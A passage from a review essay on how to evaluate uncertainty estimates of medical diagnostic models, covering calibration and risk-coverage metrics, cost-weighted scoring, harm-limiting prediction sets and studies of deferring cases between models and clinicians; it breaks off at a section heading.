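With ECE, however, the effect of changing one patient's risk depends on other patients' risks. Suppose an evaluator groups together all risks between 40% and 60%, and the group contains two women, one of whom has cancer. The model raises the first woman's risk from 45% to 55%. If the second woman's risk is 55%, the group average moves from 50% to 55%, away from the observed frequency of 50%, and ECE gets worse. If the second woman's risk is 45%, the average moves from 45% to 50%, and ECE gets better. The decision about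 the first woman is the same in both cases, so no costs could account for the difference. AURC and AUCmis also depend on other patients' risks, because they depend on how patients rank against each other.

The argument only covers decisions that doctors make one patient at a time. If a hospital lets a model answer a fixed number of the cases it is most certain about, one patient's score affects whether another patient sees a doctor, so the ordering of the scores matters. AURC is the average error rate over all such quotas, so it fits this kind of decision if every quota is equally likely and all errors are equally bad.

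### Choosing the weights openly

Schneider and colleagues address this by stating the weights. To build one of their prior-weighted utility metrics, a benchmark designer chooses a type of decision and a plausible distribution of costs, then averages the cost of a model's decisions over that distribution. The result is still a proper scoring rule. For yes/no decisions, they use a distribution that peaks at a threshold of 10%, with 90% of its weight between about 3% and 36% and less than 1% above 50%.

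They tested this by training ten kinds of classifier on five public datasets, one of which is medical (heart disease). They ranked the classifiers by each score and by the actual cost of yes/no decisions, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The table gives medians over 100 repetitions.

| Score | Heart disease | Range over the five datasets |
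|---|---|---|
| Prior-weighted metric | 0.58 | 0.58 to 0.80 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.69 |
| Brier score | 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.72 |
| ECE | 0.37 | 0.16 to 0.61 |
| AURC | 0.34 | 0.34 to 0.74 |
| Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.24 to 0.71 |
| AUCmis | 0.20 | −0.38 to 0.76 |

The test favoured the new metric because its thresholds came from the same distribution as the metric's weights. When the researchers moved the typical threshold to 20%, 50% and even 90%, the metric stayed among the best, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the two ordinary proper scoring rules did nearly as well. On heart disease, the new metric ordered roughly 79% of pairs of classifiers correctly (τ = 0.58), against 75% for the log-likelihood and 69% for ECE, so the case against ECE is stronger than the case against the log-likelihood.

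The results were weaker for decisions that involve picking a few cases from a large pool, as a clinic with few appointments might do. The version of the metric designed for these decisions reached a τ of 0.24 on heart disease, and the range across repetitions included zero, but its τ was still higher than that of every conventional score there.

Three applied case studies used real payoffs, but none was clinical. In the main one, a Belgian wind farm sells electricity a day ahead and pays a penalty if it produces more or less than it bid, so it may do better not to bid when its forecast is uncertain. Schneider and colleagues ranked ten forecasting models by each score and by the money they would have made in December 2024. The median correlation (τ) between the two rankings was −0.24 for ECE, −0.16 for the log-likelihood, −0.07 for AURC and 0.07 for AUCmis. It was 0.16 for both of the new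 metrics, with the middle 90% of results running from −0.16 to 0.38 for one and from −0.11 to 0.42 for the other. Schneider and colleagues describe this as stable positive alignment, but a correlation of 0.16 with a range that includes zero is weak evidence. In the other two studies, the metric built for that type of decision came first for credit approval and second for peer-to-peer lending.

### A test on heart rhythm recordings

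*From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (Bench, November 2026) tested the same idea in medicine, using a model that detects atrial fibrillation from the optical sensor in a wearable device. Atrial fibrillation is a rapid, uncoordinated heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Bench first recalibrated the model's probabilities on separate data, which lowered ECE from 0.087 to 0.059, and then converted each probability into an expected cost in dollars.

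In Bench's model, a false positive costs about $690, for a confirmatory test and a doctor's visit. The cost of a false negative is the yearly chance of a stroke times $44,929, the price of treating one. Bench tried yearly chances of 2.5%, 3.7% and 5.5%, which make a false negative cost about $1,120, $1,660 and $2,470. The corresponding decision thresholds are 38%, 29% and 22%.

Two recordings with the same certainty score can have very different expected costs. For patients at the highest stroke risk, a recording with a 90% probability of atrial fibrillation gets a positive label, which has a 10% chance of wasting $690, so the expected cost is $69. A recording with a 10% probability gets a negative label, which has a 10% chance of costing $2,470, so the expected cost is $247. Both labels have a certainty score of 90%, but a hospital that prioritized double-checks by expected cost would check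 the second recording first.

Bench compared discarding the least certain predictions with discarding those with the highest expected cost, using 15,377 recordings. He varied the share of predictions that the model kept from 10% to 100% and calculated the average actual cost per kept recording. He then repeated the test with random noise added to the signals to see what happens when the data change.

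| Yearly stroke risk if missed | Change in cost, original data | Change in cost, noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | −3.5% | +0.5% |
| 3.7% | −8.1% | −3.8% |
| 5.5% | −13.2% | −12.9% |

Negative figures mean that filtering by cost led to lower costs than filtering by certainty. The advantage grew as the costs of the two kinds of error became more unequal, as expected, since the two rules would rank recordings identically if those costs were equal. The noise in this table raised the number of false positives (at a 50% cut-off) from 409 to 3,746 and worsened calibration, but filtering by cost kept most of its advantage at the highest stroke risk. With milder noise, filtering by cost led to lower costs when the model kept most recordings but higher costs when it kept few. With stronger noise, it helped only when the error costs were very unequal and the model kept most recordings.

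Part of the gain comes from the thresholds the two rules used to label recordings, rather than from filtering. The cost rule used 38%, 29% and 22%, while the certainty rule used 50%. When Bench gave both rules a 50% threshold, the pattern remained but the differences shrank. His calculation also assigns no cost to discarded recordings, because he assumes the device can take another reading. That may be reasonable for a wristband, but not for a scan that a radiologist then has to read. Bench calls the cost model a toy, partly because it counts a year's stroke risk for every missed recording even though the device might detect the problem in the next one.

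### Risk beyond the most likely diagnosis

The calculations so far involve one disease and a yes/no decision. With several possible diagnoses, the most likely one can be a poor guide to what the patient needs. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient with chest discomfort.

| Diagnosis | Probability | Risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days | Contribution to the patient's risk |
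|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux or similar disease | 52% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Muscle or joint pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 18% | 15% | 2.7% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 8% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Aortic dissection | 4% | 50% | 2.0% |

A model that reports only "reflux" may well be right about the most likely diagnosis. But anyone who then looks up the risk for reflux will get 0.1%, while the patient's total risk, the sum of the last column, is about 5.6%. Aortic dissection has a probability of only 4% but accounts for more than a third of that total.

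Reporting a certainty score alongside the label doesn't solve this. In another of their examples, two patients have the same leading diagnosis, which has a 70% probability and carries a 1% risk. The remaining 30% probability goes to a condition with a 2% risk for one patient and a condition with a 90% risk for the other. Their overall risks are 1.3% and 27.7%. A hospital that used the top probability to decide which cases to defer would make the same decision for both patients.

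Humpherys and Jones show what this could mean for an insurer that pays for a CT scan if a patient's 30-day risk is at least 2%. The chest-pain patient has a risk of 5.6% and qualifies. If the insurer's software receives only the code for reflux, it assigns a risk of 0.1% and denies coverage. The same thing happens if it receives only the two harmless diagnoses and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%.

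Their weighted average is correct only if the probabilities are right and the risk within each diagnosis doesn't depend on anything else the model knows about the patient. The second condition often looks doubtful. A frail patient with a pulmonary embolism is presumably in more danger than a fit one, and calibrating the model wouldn't fix that. They accept that when this condition fails, the average can be worse than a well-chosen label. They add that a fair comparison would use the observed risk among patients whom the model labels "reflux", which would include the missed dissections, rather than the risk among patients who really have reflux.

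### Prediction sets that limit harm

Prediction sets raise the same problem. Under a 95% coverage target, leaving out a melanoma counts the same as leaving out a harmless mole. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026) builds each set around the action it leads to. For skin lesions, clinicians specified four actions and a cost for each action under each true diagnosis. If the patient has melanoma, routine follow-up costs 10, referral to a dermatologist 4, a biopsy 1 and an urgent specialist appointment 0.

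For every possible set of diagnoses, the method finds the action that limits the worst-case cost. It then picks the set with the lowest value of:

worst-case cost − β × probability inside the set + γ × probability of a severe disease

The last term applies only if the set's action would harm a severely ill patient. A larger β favours sets that are more likely to contain the true diagnosis, and a larger γ favours sets that lead to safe actions. Li and Yu try many combinations and check each on separate patients for set coverage and the share of severe cases that get a harmful action.

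On chest X-rays from the COVID-19 pandemic, where the harmful action was to do nothing about an abnormal image, the error rate fell from 4.68% without the γ term to 0.54% with the full method. The average modelled cost tripled, from 0.39 to 1.18, and the average set grew from 1.0 to 1.7 diagnoses out of a possible four. Some of the improvement may come from higher set coverage (99% against 95%) rather than from the γ term.

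The results on the other two datasets are less encouraging. On skin lesions, the method cut harmful errors from 1.84% to 0.66%, but its prediction sets contained an average of six of the eight possible diagnoses. Always taking a safe action produced no harmful errors and had a lower modelled cost (1.25 versus 1.53). This policy also had a lower modelled cost on retinal photographs, where neither approach made a harmful error. Under these modelled costs, a hospital would do better to take a safe action for every patient than to use the prediction sets.

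The more useful part of the paper may be its standard of evidence. Li and Yu certify a limit on harm only if the data support it after correcting for the number of policies they tried. For squamous-cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, they saw no harmful errors in 42 cases but did not certify an error rate below 5%. Even without the correction, 42 cases could have ruled out only rates above about 7% at 95% confidence. To certify a 1% limit on the COVID-19 data, they would have needed 1,233 severe cases without an error, and they had 366.

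### Whose costs?

One objection to all these methods is that people disagree about costs, as the clinicians in the ADNEX discussions did. *Decision curve analysis revisited* calls the threshold typically subjective. If decision curves show that one model is best over the whole range of thresholds, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. When the curves cross, as they do for models A and B, they show only which model each person should prefer, given their threshold. A prior-weighted metric gives a single winner by averaging over people with different values, so the winner may be the wrong model for a particular clinic. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that someone could choose the weights to favour a particular model without users noticing, and recommend publishing results for several plausible sets of weights.

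Whoever sets the costs may also leave out some of the people affected. Bench counts the money spent on treating a stroke but not the disability it causes. If a stroke counted twice as much, the threshold at the highest stroke risk would fall from 22% to 12%.

The costs of decisions are also hard to measure. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast radiotherapy, says that the benefit of a true positive and the harm of a false positive are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. But net benefit requires only the ratio of the two, and *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) points out that a clinician can give this ratio as the number of false positives they would accept per true positive.

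Researchers often pick the thresholds themselves. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* uses 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, because these are above the usual rate of bleeding after a tonsillectomy (0.8% to 3.5%) and below the point where it would be unreasonable not to act. The action could be closer monitoring or a drug that reduces bleeding. These presumably have different harms, so they should have different thresholds, and a doctor can't tell which part of a curve to read if it doesn't specify the action.

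Asking clinicians directly doesn't guarantee consistent answers either. In Li and Yu's study, one respiratory clinician set the costs for the COVID-19 X-rays, and the five clinicians involved endorsed limits of 1%, 2% and 5% on harmful errors as reference points. Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost for each patient caused harmful errors in 4.46% of severe cases, which exceeds the 1% and 2% limits. Either the costs understate how bad these errors are or those two limits are too strict. The results were also sensitive to the costs. When Li and Yu halved the cost of harmful actions, none of their policies met both the coverage target and the 1% limit, and the error rate rose to about 3%.

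Leaving the costs unstated is still no better, because a developer who selects models by accuracy or the Brier score implicitly assumes some costs.

### The missing clinician

A more serious objection is that none of these calculations includes a clinician's decision. When researchers compute net benefit for a model, they usually assume that every patient above the threshold gets treated and nobody else does. Bench says researchers have yet to test whether expected costs would help clinicians understand a prediction or make better decisions, and Humpherys and Jones say much the same about probabilities.

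Leaving out the doctor's review can change which model looks better, even if everyone agrees on how bad each kind of error is. At a 10% threshold, model A had a net benefit of 0.058 and model B had 0.054. Now suppose that a doctor reviews every alarm, correctly dismisses half of the false ones and keeps all the cancers. That leaves model A with 80 cancers and 100 false alarms, and model B with 90 cancers and 160 false alarms. Their net benefits become 0.069 and 0.072, so B is now better. If the doctor also dismissed some real cancers, the result could change again.

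This objection applies to scoring the model alone, not to net benefit itself. Researchers could apply the same formula to the final decisions doctors make with the model's output in front of them. They would then need to know which mistakes the doctors make, and whether the doctors would have missed the ten extra cancers that model B finds.

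## The case for scoring clinician and model as one system

Suppose a model analyzes 1,000 ovarian scans and gives high-confidence answers on 800 of them. Doctors read the same scans without seeing the model's answers.

| | 800 scans the model is sure of | 200 scans it is unsure of | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| Doctors' errors | 80 | 40 | 120 |

If the model answers the 800 scans and doctors read the other 200, they make 40 + 40 = 80 errors. That is fewer than either would make alone, and the doctors read only a fifth of the scans.

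Suppose instead that the scans that are hard for the model are also hard for the doctors, who get 80 of the 200 wrong. The joint error total rises to 120, which is worse than the model alone. The model hasn't changed, so its ECE, Brier score, log-likelihood, AURC and AUCmis are the same. The doctors' own error total across all 1,000 scans can also stay at 120, if they get only 40 of the other 800 wrong. A hospital therefore can't tell whether deferral helps unless it knows how its doctors do on the cases the model would send them.

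### The joint risk-coverage curve

Konuk and colleagues therefore propose to count every final diagnosis, whoever made it. Their joint risk-coverage curve plots

JRC(τ) = Rₘ(τ) + Rₕ(τ)

where τ is the model's coverage, Rₘ is the model's errors on the cases it answers and Rₕ is the doctors' errors on the rest. For the sum to be an error rate, both counts have to be divided by the total number of patients. In the first version of the example, the joint risk at 80% coverage is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. At full coverage it is the model's own error rate, 0.11, and at zero coverage it is the doctors', 0.12.

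A random certainty score would give a straight line between those two ends. At 80% coverage the line is at 0.8 × 0.11 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.112, so using the model's score leads to 32 fewer errors per 1,000 scans than choosing 200 scans at random. In the second version of the example the joint risk is 0.120, so the hospital would do better choosing at random.

AURC can't show this because it leaves out the deferred cases. In both versions, the error rate on the cases the model keeps falls from 11% at full coverage to 5% at 80% coverage. Going by that curve alone, a model with a good certainty score should answer as few cases as possible.

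Konuk and colleagues also plot a joint F1 score, using the true positives, false positives and false negatives of model and doctors together:

JF1C(τ) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

To compare models with one number, the paper uses the area under either curve between a minimum coverage γ and full coverage. It suggests 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 for γ. The area under the joint F1 curve can't exceed 1 − γ, and dividing the area by 1 − γ gives the average joint F1. With γ = 0.5, an area of 0.394 means an average joint F1 of about 0.79.

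### The ovarian ultrasound experiment

Drawing these curves requires a doctor's opinion on every test case. Konuk and colleagues had about 14 opinions per case, from 66 doctors, half of them experts. The images came from 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries, and the true diagnoses came from tissue examination.

The study compared seven models built on the same type of network: the ordinary network, the network with temperature scaling (a simple recalibration), test-time augmentation, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble, SWAG and SVGD. It tested each model on 278 patients from centres included in training, on patients from two hospitals excluded from training, and on patients scanned with 15 ultrasound devices that were also excluded.

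The first workflow is plain deferral to one doctor. In the second, called arbitration, the model and a non-expert both read every scan, and an expert decides if the two disagree or the model is unsure.

All the joint systems did better than doctors alone or the model alone, provided the coverage (the share of cases left to the model) was right. On unseen devices, F1 rose by about 4% over both while doctors did 75% less reading. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to doctors made the results worse. For patients from familiar centres, that point was 95% coverage for the temperature-scaled network and 60% for SVGD, so doctors were needed for 5% of cases with the first and 40% with the second. At unseen hospitals and on unseen devices, the models alone lost their advantage over doctors, and the joint system needed more help from doctors. Arbitration gave steadier results across models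 and coverage levels but required more reading by doctors.

The gain depends heavily on choosing the coverage well. For the ordinary network at familiar centres, joint F1 averaged 0.79 across coverage levels from 50% to 100%, about the same as the network alone (0.793).

### Do standard measures mislead?

Konuk and colleagues also argue that standard measures can lead to choosing the wrong model. For example, they say temperature scaling scores poorly on these measures at familiar centres but supports doctors best. Full results are in the paper's supplement, *Assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*. The joint areas below use γ = 0.5. A lower AURC and a higher joint area are better.

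| Model | AURC, familiar centres | Joint F1 area, familiar centres | AURC, unseen hospitals | Joint F1 area, unseen hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.079 | 0.394 | 0.092 | 0.368 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.077 | 0.394 | 0.092 | 0.368 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.076 | 0.393 | 0.100 | 0.364 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.080 | 0.393 | 0.102 | 0.366 |
| SWAG | 0.067 | 0.390 | 0.090 | 0.369 |
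| Ensemble | 0.068 | 0.390 | 0.079 | 0.380 |
| SVGD | 0.085 | 0.388 | 0.087 | 0.374 |

At familiar centres, SWAG and the ensemble have the best AURC but are near the bottom on the joint score. However, the best and worst joint scores differ by only about 0.012 in average F1, a gap that roughly three patients out of 278 could account for.

At unseen hospitals the joint scores are further apart, so the choice of model matters more. There, AURC, the standard measure, ranks the seven models in the same order as the joint score, except that the bottom two are swapped. The two rankings therefore differed mainly where the choice of model hardly mattered. The 1,000-scan example proves that model-only measures can mislead, but this experiment is weak evidence that they do so in practice.

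The case of temperature scaling is weaker still. The method divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. With two diagnoses, this can't change any single image's label or how the images rank by certainty, so it shouldn't affect deferral. The likely explanation is that Konuk and colleagues trained the models on single images but scored them on patients, who averaged nearly five images each. If a patient's risk is the average over her images, rescaling can change it. Three images with risks of 70%, 70% and 12% average 50.7%, so the mass is labeled malignant. With a constant of 2, the risks become 60%, 60% and 27%, which average 49.3%, and the label changes to benign.

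An accident of averaging would also explain why the benefit is so small. On the joint areas, temperature scaling beats the ordinary network at familiar centres by 0.001 for one choice of γ and ties for the other two. At unseen hospitals the two have identical F1, AURC and AUCmis. Temperature scaling's standard scores weren't especially poor either, ranking third of seven on log-likelihood and fourth on AURC.

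F1 itself is an odd choice for this purpose. If P patients have cancer, F1 equals 2TP / (TP + FP + P), and a little algebra shows how many extra false alarms cancel out the benefit of finding one more cancer:

Acceptable false alarms per extra cancer = 2/F1 − 1

At an F1 of 0.79, finding one more cancer offsets about 1.5 extra false positives. At the 10% threshold for ADNEX, it offsets nine, a rate that F1 would match only if it fell to 0.2. The rate also changes as F1 rises, so two points on the same joint F1 curve can weigh a missed cancer differently. Joint risk always weighs a missed cancer the same as a false positive. Researchers could avoid both problems without scoring the model alone by plotting the joint system's net benefit against coverage.

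### What the reviewers asked

MICCAI 2024, the conference that published the paper, also posted three anonymous reviews and a reply. All three reviewers recommended acceptance, two with reservations.

One reviewer asked why γ should be 0.5 or 0.9, and why Konuk and colleagues averaged over a range of coverage instead of comparing the models at their best points. They replied that the values are arbitrary because hospitals differ. A hospital with few doctors needs a model that works well at high coverage, and an average over the full range could favour one that doesn't. The same reviewer asked how they got one doctor's answer from 14 opinions. For each sampled case, they had drawn one doctor at random, adjusting for how many cases each doctor had read, so the curves describe a typical doctor from the group. Experts scored about five points higher on F1 than non-experts, so a hospital staffed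 only by experts or only by non-experts would have a different curve.

A second reviewer doubted that many researchers could afford a human reading of every test case. Konuk and colleagues conceded the cost but said that ignoring the doctors leads to worse choices. The reviewer also objected that in cancer care a physician makes the final decision and uses the model as a tool, so a better test would let doctors see its predictions. Konuk and colleagues agreed that this is realistic in many settings, but said that testing it would require an expensive prospective study, which they planned to do. They defended having the model read first, saying that hospitals are likely to adopt this use within years.

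The most important limitation they report is that the deferral cut-off that worked best on validation patients sent too few cases to doctors at unseen hospitals. The joint system still beat both doctors alone and the model alone there, and the error was smaller for unseen devices. At familiar centres, the same cut-off worked nearly as well as possible on test patients. They advise each new site to collect a small set of cases before choosing a cut-off, with readings from doctors about as experienced as those who will use the system.

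### Learning when to defer

Using a cut-off on certainty means assuming that doctors are most useful where the model is least sure. Researchers at Google and DeepMind instead built a system, CoDoC, that uses data to learn where doctors do better. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, and a journal published the work in 2023.

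CoDoC works with an existing model that nobody can modify. As Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, explain, it needs only three facts about each past case: the model's score for disease (from 0 to 1), the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. From these it estimates, for each score, what would happen if clinicians took over all the patients with that score. The goal is to maximise

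λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the hospital chooses. Say that scores just below the model's cut-off contain 5% of all cancers and 10% of all healthy women. The model calls every one of these women healthy. Clinicians would find 60% of these cancers but raise false alarms for 20% of the healthy women. Deferral would then raise sensitivity by 3 percentage points and lower specificity by 2. It is worthwhile if λ is 0.5, but not if λ is 0.3.

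Unlike F1, this goal trades false alarms against extra cancers found at a constant rate, which depends on λ and how common the disease is. If 1.6% of women have cancer, as in CoDoC's British test data, setting λ = 0.5 means accepting about 61 false alarms for each extra cancer found.

With few past cases, many cut-offs fit the data equally well, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing made almost no difference when there was plenty of data, but it did better than a plain search for cut-offs on a small American dataset.

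The British test used the screening mammograms of 25,856 women, 414 of whom had breast cancer within 39 months. Two readers see each mammogram in the British programme, and sometimes a third decides. The tuberculosis test used chest X-rays from Bangladesh, where either a radiologist or one of five commercial models can decide who needs a laboratory test. Each cell in the table gives sensitivity, then specificity, in per cent.

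| Test | Clinicians | Model | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, aiming for specificity | 67.6, 96.1 | 64.9, 93.9 | 68.3, 96.9 |
| UK mammograms, aiming for sensitivity | 67.6, 96.1 | 64.9, 93.9 | 71.0, 95.1 |
| New York mammograms | 96.7, 84.5 | 86.7, 70.0 | 96.7, 90.9 |
| Tuberculosis, model 3 | 89.4, 62.4 | 89.7, 62.7 | 89.2, 67.7 |
| Tuberculosis, model 5 | 89.4, 62.4 | 92.8, 69.1 | 91.8, 71.7 |

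In the first row, CoDoC found as many cancers as double reading with fewer false positives, and it used 0.7 human readings per woman instead of 2.1. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, but the rounded specificities in the table imply about 20%.

The second row is harder to judge. The paper describes the specificity as non-inferior to double reading, but it used a margin of five percentage points. Per 10,000 women, CoDoC would find about five more cancers and raise about 100 more false alarms. The extra cancers found may well justify the extra false alarms. The New York result looks the most impressive, but its sensitivities are based on only about 30 cancers.

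In the British data, CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader who was not in its training data. This matters for anyone who wants to use such a system, because a hospital's staff will differ from the doctors it was trained on. CoDoC did less well with women over 70, for whom the model's specificity was much worse than the readers'. It made up most of the difference but did not outperform the readers.

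CoDoC significantly improved results for three of the five tuberculosis models, but not for the two strongest. Dvijotham and colleagues then checked whether any deferral rule based on the model's score could have helped those two. They allowed the rule to defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitted it to the test cases themselves, which would normally be invalid. Even this rule barely improved on the models alone. Radiologists were less accurate than these two models overall, and deferring to them would not have helped much in any range of scores. A hospital could run the same check on its own past cases before it pays for a deferral system.

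All of these results come from old records. They rest on the assumption that a clinician reads a deferred case as they would any other. Other researchers have tested that assumption directly. Trials in breast screening have since used AI scores to route real patients.

### Who is right when the other is unsure?

In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023) examined how certain both doctors and a model were when checking chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a lung injury that kills about 40% of patients and that doctors often miss. Nine physicians rated 414 X-rays from 115 intensive-care patients on a scale from 1 (certainly not ARDS) to 8 (certainly ARDS). Ratings of 4 or 5 counted as uncertain, as did model probabilities in the equivalent range, about 36% to 64%.

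| X-rays | Share of all | Physicians' accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 80.8% | 84.7% |
| Physician uncertain | 5.6% | 62.6% | 79.4% |
| Model uncertain | 20.8% | 69.8% | 59.6% |

The first version of the 1,000-scan example assumes this pattern. Physicians and the model each did better where the other was unsure, and both were unsure about only 1.7% of the X-rays. In the last row, physicians are about 10 percentage points more accurate than the model on 21% of the cases, so deferring those cases to them adds about 2 points to the model's overall accuracy.

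Farzaneh and colleagues compared several ways of combining the two.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Physician readings per 100 X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Model first, physician if it is unsure | 86.9% | 21 |
| Physician first, model if the physician is unsure | 82.4% | 100 |
| Simple average of both ratings | 86.0% | 100 |
| Weighted average of both ratings | 87.1% | 100 |
| Both read, second physician if they disagree | 87.1% | 123 |

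Letting the physician go first helped little because physicians rarely said they were unsure. A few physicians' confidence ratings bore little relation to their accuracy. The weighted average, which usually gave the model 70% of the weight, was at best marginally better than letting the model go first and would require nearly five times as many readings.

The study is small, and the confidence intervals for the model alone (80.6% to 88.7%) and for the model with deferral (83.5% to 90.3%) overlap substantially. Deferral was more accurate than the physician alone for eight of the nine physicians, but the difference was statistically significant for only three. The reference diagnosis was a majority vote of the other physicians, so a correct model answer would be marked wrong if most of them had missed the diagnosis. The physicians also didn't know that an uncertain rating could pass the decision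 to the model, and Farzaneh and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians might have rated differently if they had known.

### Combining two lists of diagnoses

Deferral always discards one opinion. The averages in the ARDS study keep both, but they only work for a yes/no question. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, proposed in October 2025 that doctor and model build a prediction set together. The doctor first lists the plausible diagnoses. The model then removes some and adds others, aiming for the smallest set that meets two conditions:

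- If the doctor's list contains the true diagnosis, the model removes it in at most a share ε of such cases.
- If the doctor's list misses the true diagnosis, the model adds it in at least a share 1 − δ of such cases.

The first condition limits the harm the model can do to a good list, and the second guarantees that it contributes something to a bad one. Noorani and colleagues proved that the best solution uses one cut-off for diagnoses on the doctor's list and another for the rest. Suppose a diagnosis on the doctor's list stays in the final set if its probability is at least 2%, while any other diagnosis needs at least 15% to be added. For a woman with a 12% risk of cancer, "malignant" stays in the set if her doctor listed it, but the model won't add it otherwise.

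To find the cut-offs, the developer splits past cases by whether the doctor's list included the correct answer. The first condition sets the cut-off for one group and the second for the other, much as in ordinary conformal prediction. The usual guarantee holds only if future doctors and patients resemble past ones. Since doctors may change their lists once they know what the model tends to add, a second version of the method adjusts the cut-offs after each case.

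The medical test used synthetic patient records and no doctors. The top one or two diagnoses from a rule-based diagnostic program stood in for the doctor's. The table shows set coverage and average set size for two language models. The sets from the model alone come from ordinary conformal prediction.

| "Doctor's" list | List alone | With GPT-4o | GPT-4o alone | With GPT-5 | GPT-5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
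| Top diagnosis | 71%, 1.0 | 90%, 2.8 | 88%, 4.6 | 91%, 1.6 | 91%, 1.8 |
| Top two | 87%, 2.0 | 93%, 3.1 | 90%, 9.1 | 93%, 1.7 | 93%, 2.0 |

The joint sets were smaller than the model's own at similar or better coverage, and the reduction was much larger with the weaker GPT-4o. With GPT-5, the simulated doctor shortened the list by 0.2 or 0.3 diagnoses on average. Both models are old, and a stronger one might leave even less for the doctor to add, but real doctors could know things missing from a synthetic record. The joint sets were also smaller than the model's own on photographs blurred with noise, where the lists came from real people's answers.

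Someone still has to choose a diagnosis or a treatment from the joint set, and neither condition covers that choice.

### Further work by the ovarian group

Christiansen and colleagues, who ran the ovarian experiment, studied the same patients again with a better model. They trained transformers, a newer type of neural network, and tested each one on a hospital it had never seen, for 2,660 patients in all. They then simulated a workflow similar to the earlier arbitration setting, in which the model and an examiner both assess the patient and, if they disagree, an expert decides. The referral doesn't depend on the model's certainty.

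In the table, "current practice" means a non-expert refers a case to an expert if it is uncertain or appears malignant. The last column is calculated from the reported sensitivities and specificities and the proportion of patients who had cancer (41%).

| Who decides | Examinations per patient | F1 | Net benefit at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 1.52 | 77.2% | 0.293 |
| One expert | 1 | 79.5% | 0.325 |
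| Model alone | 1 | 83.5% | 0.338 |
| Model and non-expert, then expert | 1.19 | 82.7% | 0.340 |
| Model and expert, then second expert | 1.15 | 83.6% | 0.342 |

Compared with current practice, the model and non-expert together were more accurate and cut referrals to experts by 63%. Compared with the model alone, however, adding one expert and sometimes a second raised F1 by only 0.06 percentage points, and adding a non-expert appears to have lowered it. The non-expert workflow had a slightly higher net benefit than the model alone because it found a few more cancers, so whether the doctors helped or hurt depends on the measure.

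Net benefit also depends on the cut-off. The model called a mass malignant if the risk was above 50%, a cut-off that suits few doctors. At a 10% threshold, giving every woman in this group the extensive operation would also have a net benefit of 0.342. When Christiansen and colleagues lowered the cut-off until the model's specificity matched the experts', its sensitivity rose from 84.9% to 89.3%. That gives a net benefit of 0.353, so changing the cut-off raised net benefit more than adding the experts did.

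This result is similar to what CoDoC's check found for the two best tuberculosis models, and it suggests that joint systems have less to offer as models improve. It isn't conclusive, because the examiners saw images but no clinical information, and a rule based on certainty might have chosen better cases for the experts. The doctors' accuracy fell sharply on cases they called uncertain, while the model's fell only modestly.

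The group has also set up two studies of new patients, both described in the ISRCTN trial registry. The first, *Can ovarian cancer detection be improved using AI-driven diagnostic support* (ISRCTN, 2023), began enrolling patients in 2021 and aimed for more than 700 in seven countries by the end of 2025. The researchers run the model only after all the patients have been examined, and the examiners never see its output. The registry entry, last edited in September 2025, lists no results. Because the doctors and the model assess the same patients separately, researchers could use the data to plot a joint risk-coverage curve, but the study's main aim is to compare their accuracy.

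In the second, ISRCTN's *A clinical feasibility and performance study on the use of IntelligynAI* (2024), physicians at one Stockholm hospital get the model's risk estimate and a proposed course of action within seconds, during the examination. The study has no comparison group without AI and is due to end in December 2026. Its main outcomes are the physicians' confidence, satisfaction and workload, and diagnostic accuracy is a secondary outcome. Karolinska Institutet's *AI can improve ovarian cancer diagnoses* (2025) says a randomised study at several centres will follow, to measure the effect on patient management and costs. It also discloses that three of the researchers own shares in Intelligyn, the company through which the group has applied for a patent.

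## The case for measuring what clinicians decide with the AI in front of them

In the joint systems of the previous section, a fixed rule determines which answer is used. Many doctors will instead see the model's output and decide for themselves, like the physicians in the Stockholm study. Suppose a doctor has already decided to refer a woman to a cancer surgeon, and the model then estimates her risk at 3%. If the doctor refers her anyway, she gets the same care she would have had without the model, however well calibrated the estimate is. Supporters of the fourth view conclude that an uncertainty estimate has no value until it changes what a clinician does, so researchers have to observe clinicians' decisions.

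The same estimate may also lead to different decisions depending on how the software displays it. In a hypothetical example from Humpherys and Jones, a model gives a breast lesion a 70% chance of being "probably benign", a category in which 1% of lesions are cancer, and a 30% chance of being "low suspicion", in which 6% are. The software could display "probably benign, 70% certain" or "2.5% risk of cancer". Radiologists reserve "probably benign" for lesions with a risk of up to about 2%, so the second display might prompt a biopsy where the first would not. Both displays would score the same on all five standard measures because they come from the same probabilities.

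### What clinicians ask for

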